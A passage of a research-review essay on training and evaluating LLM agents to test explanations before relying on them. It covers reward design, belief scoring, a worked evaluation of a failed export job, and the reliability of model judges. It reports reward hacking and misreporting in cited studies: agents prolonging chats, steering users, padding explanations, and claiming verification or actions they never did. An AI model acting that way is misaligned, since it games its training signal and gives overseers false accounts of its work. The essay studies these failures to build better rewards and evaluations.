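An agent that misreads evidence also gets less reward for collecting it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that this can stall training. They separate the ability to choose informative actions from the ability to update beliefs correctly from the results. Suppose a good question would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points if the agent always used the reply. If it uses only one reply in ten, the question adds 4 points, which random variation between episodes easily hides. And if the agent rarely asks good questions, it gets few useful replies to learn from.

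Under a list of technical assumptions, Zou and colleagues prove limits on how fast each ability can grow while both are weak. Leaving out terms that vanish for small training steps, the limits are:

> growth in questioning ≤ a × current skill at updating beliefs
>
> growth in updating ≤ b × current quality of questions + c × current skill at updating beliefs

The constants a, b and c depend on the task and the size of the training step. When both abilities are near zero, both limits are too, and the agent can stay stuck for many training steps. Zou and colleagues call this "information self-locking".

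They also found signs of it in practice. In a medical task called MediQ, an agent questions a simulated patient and then picks a diagnosis. Outcome training raised the reward, but the agent's questions didn't become more informative. When the researchers replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown", the untrained agent's score fell from 41.3% to 30.5%, and the trained agent's fell from 61.0% to 55.5%. The trained agent still scored higher without the patient's replies than the untrained agent did with them. The trained agent had improved mainly at guessing the diagnosis from the opening description, and it stuck to its first judgment more often.

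In another test, Zou and colleagues kept an agent's questions fixed but passed the replies to a better belief updater. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with high rewards. The agent had been asking some useful questions, but it updated its beliefs poorly, so the training rewards did not reflect the value of those questions.

The proposed remedy, AReW, keeps the outcome reward and adds rough labels to individual steps. A question gets +1 if it brings out new information and −1 if it doesn't. A belief update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the true answer rises and −1 if it falls. The algorithm then moves credit within each episode from the negative steps to the positive ones. If an episode has two questions labeled +1 and four labeled −1, each positive one gains a half and each negative one loses a quarter, so the adjustments cancel out. A single setting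 controls how strong the adjustments are.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | Outcome reward (PPO) | Labels on questions | Labels on questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 39.0% | 50.5% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.3% | 37.3% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.3% | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.3% |
| Inferring preferences, three attributes at a time | 10.0% | 18.3% | 32.0% | 80.3% |

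PPO is another common training algorithm. The 50.5% for outcome training on the medical task is lower than the 61.0% in the "Unknown" test, so the two runs evidently differed.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Zou and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random to test how much label accuracy mattered. With half of them flipped, the labels carry no information, so by the paper's own theory they should add nothing. Yet the score on the preference task was 30.3%, 12 points above plain outcome training. Scores also varied erratically as more labels were flipped, rising from 40.0% with a tenth flipped to 65.0% with a fifth. Differences of about ten points between runs may therefore mean little. The gain from 18.3% to 80.3% is too large to dismiss this way, and the 21-point gain on hard troubleshooting probably is too.

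A label for new information is also easy to exploit. An agent could get the label by asking for new facts that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and only the outcome reward would discourage this.

### What other trainers reward

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) documents two ways agents gamed a reward for belief. Its method, CURIO, trained a simulated teacher to find out whether a student preferred stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a separate model estimated the probability of each preference from the conversation.

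Some versions rewarded the agent at every turn for the accuracy of its estimate, and the agent learned to prolong the conversation to collect more rewards. Rewarding only the increase in accuracy removes that incentive. If the probability the agent assigns to the true preference rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the total reward is 0.4 however many turns it takes. Another version rewarded certainty, whether or not the estimate was right. The agent then steered conversations towards one type, and in one example the teacher insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. A debugging agent rewarded for certainty could similarly look only at evidence that favoured its first explanation.

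Nath and colleagues' reward for eliminating candidates is harder to exploit because it follows from the rules of the game. On average, a question eliminates a share 2p(1 − p) of the candidates, where p is the fraction for which the answer would be "yes". That share is one half for a question that splits the candidates evenly and about 2% for a guess at one number in a hundred. But a lucky guess eliminates every other number and earns nearly the full reward. RLVB avoids this by scoring an action before its result is known. Nath and colleagues also warn that their agents might ask people too many questions.

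*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. The agent plays text adventures and keeps a list of claims, each with one of seven certainty labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The judge compares the claims with the true state of the game. This has the same problem as the outcome reward, because if a key is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, a claim that names the right drawer can get full marks by luck. A further bonus rewards the agent for using all the labels evenly, which it could earn by attaching labels that express doubt to things it knows.

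That may have happened to some extent. Claims labeled "unknown" were true 68% of the time early on and 54% later. Singh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities and calculated a Brier score, which measures the squared error of a forecast. It improved from 0.40 to 0.28. That is still worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, although they describe it as well below 0.25. Part of the problem is that the conversion treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. The labels at the top of the scale were much more reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims true. But the agent's instructions define "confirmed" as directly observed, so these figures don't show that it had tested any explanations.

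The labels still seemed useful for choosing actions. The larger of two models succeeded in 79.3% of games when it had seven labels and 65.3% when it had only two, "confirmed" and "unknown".

*Bayesian teaching* trains models by imitation, without rewards. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. The users didn't state their preferences, so the models had to infer them from earlier choices. Some models learned to copy the users' actual choices, while others learned to copy the best guesses of a program that followed Bayes' rule. The program's guesses were often wrong in the early rounds.

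| Final-round accuracy | Copying the right answers | Copying the Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% | 68% |

The program itself reached 81%. In the first round, the right answer depends on preferences that nobody could yet know, so a model that copies it learns nothing about how to use evidence. The evidence supports a Bayesian guess even when the guess turns out to be wrong.

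In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read one of these models' beliefs about the user from its internal states. The version trained to copy right answers had more information about the user in those states than its recommendations reflected, while the Bayesian version used its beliefs about as well as it could. Like RLVB, Bayesian teaching seems to have strengthened the link between belief and action, though it also improved the beliefs.

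A model that copies a teacher has no score to game, but it can't easily learn more than the teacher shows it. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), one teacher, an ordinary language model trying to identify a hidden circuit, asked the most informative question only 30% of the time. Its students still had the lowest imitation errors, because its questions were the easiest to predict.

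### From puzzles to broken software

RLVB needs a complete list of possible answers and the probability of each observation under each one. Nobody has such a list for a failed export. Training with an estimated list could teach an agent to treat the last remaining explanation as confirmed. If a simulator included only the shorter timeout, the connection shortage and the network fault, it would reward the agent for blaming the timeout as soon as it had ruled out the other two. If the real cause were the database's changed address, the agent would then confidently blame the wrong thing.

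Planted faults could help a trainer estimate how likely each possible cause is. For example, the trainer could search the saved incidents in Cloud-OpsBench for those that match everything an agent has seen, then count their causes. If 50 incidents match, 30 with a mistyped label and 20 with crashed programs, the estimated posterior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the reward should favour another check over an answer. The matching would have to ignore incidental details such as times and machine names. The probabilities would also reflect how often the designers planted each fault, which may be very different from how often it occurs in real systems.

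A simpler reward could use the benchmark's evidence graphs to credit an answer only if the agent had observed the facts that justify it. But an agent could learn to open the right files without understanding them.

Two changes would bring this kind of training closer to real debugging. First, some incidents should have a cause that isn't on the agent's list, and in those cases the agent should earn the highest reward for reporting that the cause is still unknown and naming the next test. Second, the penalty for a wrong answer should depend on what the agent does with that answer, whereas RLVB's penalty for an early answer reflects only the chance that it is wrong.

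Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, do not train the models but let them query a separate program that tracks what is still uncertain, such as where an object might be. This improved the models' decisions in text games, but the researchers had to write the program by hand for each game, which requires the same advance knowledge of the possibilities.

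The results closest to operations work are Zou and colleagues' troubleshooting scores and their trial on simulated telecom support, where both the agent and the customer could make repairs. When trained on the outcome reward alone, the agent increasingly got the customer to do the repairs and used its own tools less. AReW raised its average reward from 0.20 to 0.50. In a version without a customer, however, the positive labels came partly from the benchmark's list of expected actions. If the main trial used the same labels, the agent may have learned the repair steps without getting better at diagnosis.

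The agents improved on RoboQuest without training on its tasks, which gives some reason to expect the habit of waiting to transfer. About one action in five met a requirement on RoboQuest, so agents that persisted soon made progress. In MineSweeper and a maze game, where a typical step revealed almost nothing, RLVB did not improve results even though the agents had trained on those games. An agent reading thousands of log lines may be in a similar position, and would need to learn which line to look for as well as when to stop. Sin and colleagues and Zou and colleagues also trained only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Nath and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which may already track evidence better, would still need this kind of credit.

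## How to measure whether an agent tests before it relies

Training or choosing a more careful agent requires a score that separates checking from lucky guessing. An outcome measure can't do this, because a lucky guess gets full marks.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looked for weak runs among 1,136 in which a coding agent's repair had passed the tests. It compared each run with a map of other successful runs on the same task, and scored how orderly the run was and how much of the map it covered. On this measure 10.7% were "Lucky Passes", with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. These rates don't measure untested explanations, since only 19 of the 122 lucky runs fell into the category for short runs with no verification, and 15 were valid but unusual solutions. The score also can't penalise a bad habit that the runs in the map share, such as never testing the diagnosis.

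### Checks for show

A process measure that counts checks is easy to game. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked an action, by citing the facts behind the decision. They knew the program's rules, so they could calculate exactly which facts mattered. One reward gave credit if the cited facts were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871. The size of the effect varied across ten replications, but the reward that allowed padding did worse than the true score in all of them.

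Rewarding only the correct decision was no better at improving the reasons. When one explanation was better than another, that reward favoured the worse one about half the time.

A debugging agent that earned credit for every check could learn to open every log it can find. A model judge might reward this, since *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a bias towards longer runs, whether or not the extra steps add anything.

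Labeling a claim as verified takes even less effort than checking it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent fetched an article about a ranked list of artworks and got only its introduction. The agent still gave a work's place on the list and wrote "I've got everything verified now", and the run passed.

### Four exports that look the same

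Cloud-OpsBench's evidence graphs record whether an agent collected the facts behind its answer, but not whether it used them. An evaluation can check both by giving the agent several cases that start the same way. The sketch below does this for the failed export, with invented costs.

In all four cases, the export fails at 02:00 with "connection timed out", twenty minutes after a deploy that cut the job's timeout to ten seconds. The hidden cause is the shorter timeout (A), a shortage of connections (B), a network fault (C) or a change to the database's address (D). The logs, deploy history and ticket are identical across cases. The ticket reads "The new release broke the export, please roll it back", which is plausible in every case but true only in A. The agent's instructions list the four causes as having been equally common.

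An agent that investigates no further sees the same text every time, so the hidden cause can't affect its answer. If it names the causes with probabilities a, b, c and d, which add up to 1, its average accuracy is

> ¼a + ¼b + ¼c + ¼d = ¼

No skill at guessing can raise that figure, and neither can trusting the ticket. The agent can also run some checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the job log again | The same timeout message in all four cases |
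| Read the deploy history again | The same deploy in all four cases |
| Run the job again | Success in all four cases, because the trouble has passed by 02:30 |
| Open a recording of the 02:00 connection attempt | A: the job gave up just before the database answered. B: the database had no free connection. C: messages to the right address got lost. D: the job called the old address |

The agent can tell the causes apart only from the recording. The trouble returns the next night unless the agent has made the right repair, such as restoring the old timeout for A or adding connections for B. There is no penalty for the right repair and a penalty of 10 for a wrong one. The agent can also roll back the release, as requested in the ticket, but that deletes everything customers have entered since 01:40 and carries a penalty of 100.

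If testing were always the best choice, the evaluation would reward agents that check too much, as SLEUTH's agent did when it ran out of turns. The price of the recording should therefore vary, and in some cases the right action should be the same whatever the cause.

| Situation | Average cost with the recording | Average cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| The recording costs 1 | 1 | 7.5 |
| The recording costs 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
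| The recording costs 1, but the company will retire the job tomorrow | 1 | 0 |

The 7.5 comes from a three-in-four chance of choosing the wrong repair. In the last situation, the agent only has to run the job once more, which works whatever the cause. Combining the three situations with the four causes gives twelve cases. The average loss per case is 3.7 for an agent that always opens the recording, 5.0 for one that never opens it, and 2.8 for one that opens it only when doing so lowers the expected loss.

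A second set of cases should leave D off the list of causes. An agent that opens the recording will then see the job calling an address with no database, which fits none of the three listed causes. It should report a new cause or leave the question open. If it picks one of the three anyway, it has accepted the best explanation on the list even though that explanation doesn't fit the evidence.

### Scoring a run

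Each run gets four separate scores:

1. Did the agent name the hidden cause?
2. Did it open the recording before changing anything? If the recording isn't worth its price, the right choice is to leave it closed.
3. Did the status it gave match the evidence? "Confirmed" requires a recording that points to the named cause. A successful rerun after a repair supports "tested" at most.
4. Was the action proportionate? It was if no other available choice, including opening the recording first, had a lower expected cost on the evidence the agent had.

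Suppose the cause is A and the recording costs 1. An agent reads the log twice, restores the old timeout and runs the job successfully. It reports "Confirmed: the shorter timeout caused this", with 95% confidence. The table shows the scores for this run, for the same behaviour when the cause is D, and for a run in which another agent opens the recording, makes the right repair and reports D with 98% confidence.

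| | Guess, cause A | Guess, cause D | Recording opened, cause D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause right | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discriminating test before the action | No | No | Yes |
| Status matches the evidence | No | No | Yes |
| Action proportionate | No | No | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0004 |

The first run's action counts as disproportionate even though the repair was right, because the agent accepted an expected loss of 7.5 when it could have accepted a loss of 1.

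An agent could open the recording, ignore its contents, and report its original guess. It would pass the second score, but its accuracy across the four causes would stay at 25%. Matched cases therefore show whether an agent uses a test's result, which we can't learn from counts of tests, including the number game's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests.

For a stated probability p, the Brier score in the last row is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent does best on average by stating the probability it actually believes. If the claim is true with probability q, the average score is

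> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what the agent states, and it is smallest when p equals q. Without the recording, q is 0.25, so stating 95% gives an average score of 0.68, while stating 25% gives 0.19. Opening the recording can bring the score close to zero, so the agent gains from both collecting evidence and reporting it honestly.

In the single-claim version, an agent could get a good score by naming a cause it knows to be wrong and giving it 0%. To prevent this, the evaluator should ask for the probability of each of the four causes and add up the squared errors.

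### Finding the decisive step automatically

The simulated export comes with an answer key, but somebody has to read the traces of real failures. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, automated part of this work. Their tool looks for the first mistake from which a failed run never recovered:

1. A model writes rules that the steps should obey, using the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. If an agent reports 11 T-shirt options, for example, a rule recounts them in the tool's output.
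2. The tool checks each step against the rules that apply and lists the violations with their evidence.
3. A judge model reads the run and the list, then picks the decisive step and one of nine types of failure. It may overrule a violation.

People labelled 170 failed runs for comparison. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of them and agreed closely, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.89. The judge was much less reliable at finding the exact step.

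| Failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with the violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The cloud incidents are the most similar to the export job, but they have a median of only three steps, so there is little to search. In one web task, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and based its plans on that belief. The tool picked a later symptom, a safety block at step 51, instead of the false belief.

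AgentRx also can't measure how often agents rely on untested explanations, because its benchmark contains only failed runs. A lucky guess never enters it.

### How reliable are model judges?

In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions (kappa about 0.90). In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with experts almost as well (kappa 0.851). Agreement was slightly lower on whether an agent had verified its result. *ClawTrack* explains that what counts as sufficient verification is more subjective.

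Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found judges much less reliable. They planted a single fault in a research agent's trace or report and had 14 models score the original and the altered version. The best judge gave the original a higher score in 45.7% of cases with faulty reasoning, 54.5% with faulty tool use and 47.5% with a faulty report. A tie counted as a miss, so a result below 50% isn't necessarily worse than chance. Scoring one step at a time raised GPT-5.4 from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning faults.

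These results are compatible. SkillForgeBench and ClawTrack gave the judge explicit criteria and compared its judgments with those of people, who may overlook the same faults. The REFLECT judges had to notice a small fault that the researchers knew about but had not pointed out.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a judge's detection rate needs a comparison with clean runs. Mohammadi planted faults in runs by a simulated refund agent, such as paying without checking eligibility, and kept the clean version of each run. A small judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean versions just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

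When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of those faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in the replies. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace. The judge checked the steps, found them correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. A judge that checks an agent's procedure may therefore accept an unsupported "confirmed" in the agent's report.

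The export evaluation can run mostly without model judges. A program can check the order of the tool calls and, if the agent fills in separate fields for cause, status and confidence, score those too.

### Does the written reasoning show what drove the action?

A person or model that reads a trace has to decide how much to trust the agent's stated reasons. Researchers often test such reasons by adding a hint towards a wrong answer to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39% of the time. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the reasoning in 10,276 cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, and found that the hint was acknowledged in 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6% of them, depending on which of three classifiers was used. The strictest checked whether the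 hint had served as a reason, while the others gave more credit for mentioning it. An agent can likewise mention the connection count in its diagnosis without having used it.

Other researchers change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the removals changed the answer, though some models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depended more on individual sentences. The tasks were sentiment classification and school mathematics, which a strong model may solve without written reasoning, so the result may not apply to debugging. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared how partial reasoning and neutral filler text affected decisions about whether to intervene, and found that the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest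 influence.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model settles on an action. The researchers interrupted a model at many points while it reasoned about its next move through a small maze and made it choose immediately. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit commitment, the preference nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens (short pieces of text). But when the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the model's move followed the transplanted text. This suggests that the reasoning does influence the action, but the sentence announcing a decision may come well after the model has made it. The study tested only one open model in one maze.

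*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers to test whether traces represent a model's decision process before using them as evidence. With the matched exports, researchers don't have to rely on traces. Only the contents of the recording differ between cases, so if the agent's repairs reliably follow those contents, it must be using them, whatever it writes.

### Experiments designed to break a finding

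A scientific claim may have no hidden answer to check it against. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents make plausible analyses so easy to produce that a result should count as incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Agents also make those attempts easier, so effort is no longer a good excuse for skipping them.

To illustrate the danger, they gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods, but the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. The first agent estimated a drop of 0.0045 points on the depression scale per unit of vitamin D, which falls within the second agent's 95% interval, from a drop of 0.0050 to a rise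 of 0.0060. A reader who saw only the conclusions would think the second analysis had contradicted the first.

Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a 2025 system whose agents design a series of tests to refute a hypothesis while limiting the rate of false positives. It works only on existing databases, and they argue that further analysis of old data can't replace an experiment that distinguishes between explanations. Their proposal is sound, but an agent asked to refute its own finding could choose a weak test, just as it could run a check for show. A separate agent that earned credit only for refuting the finding would have less reason to choose a weak test.

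Outsiders can check any of this only if developers publish the necessary records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call the shortage of such records and checks the "verification gap". Of the 24 research systems they examined, 20 had released code, but only 9 had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems fed results back into their next step, but only one, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, used an outside check (a physical measurement) to decide what to try next.

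The figures on released material are fairly reliable, since a second coder agreed with 90% of those labels in a sample of ten systems. The coders agreed only 50% of the time on how autonomous the systems were, so the count of nine is less certain. The second coder read only the abstracts, while the first had read the full papers.
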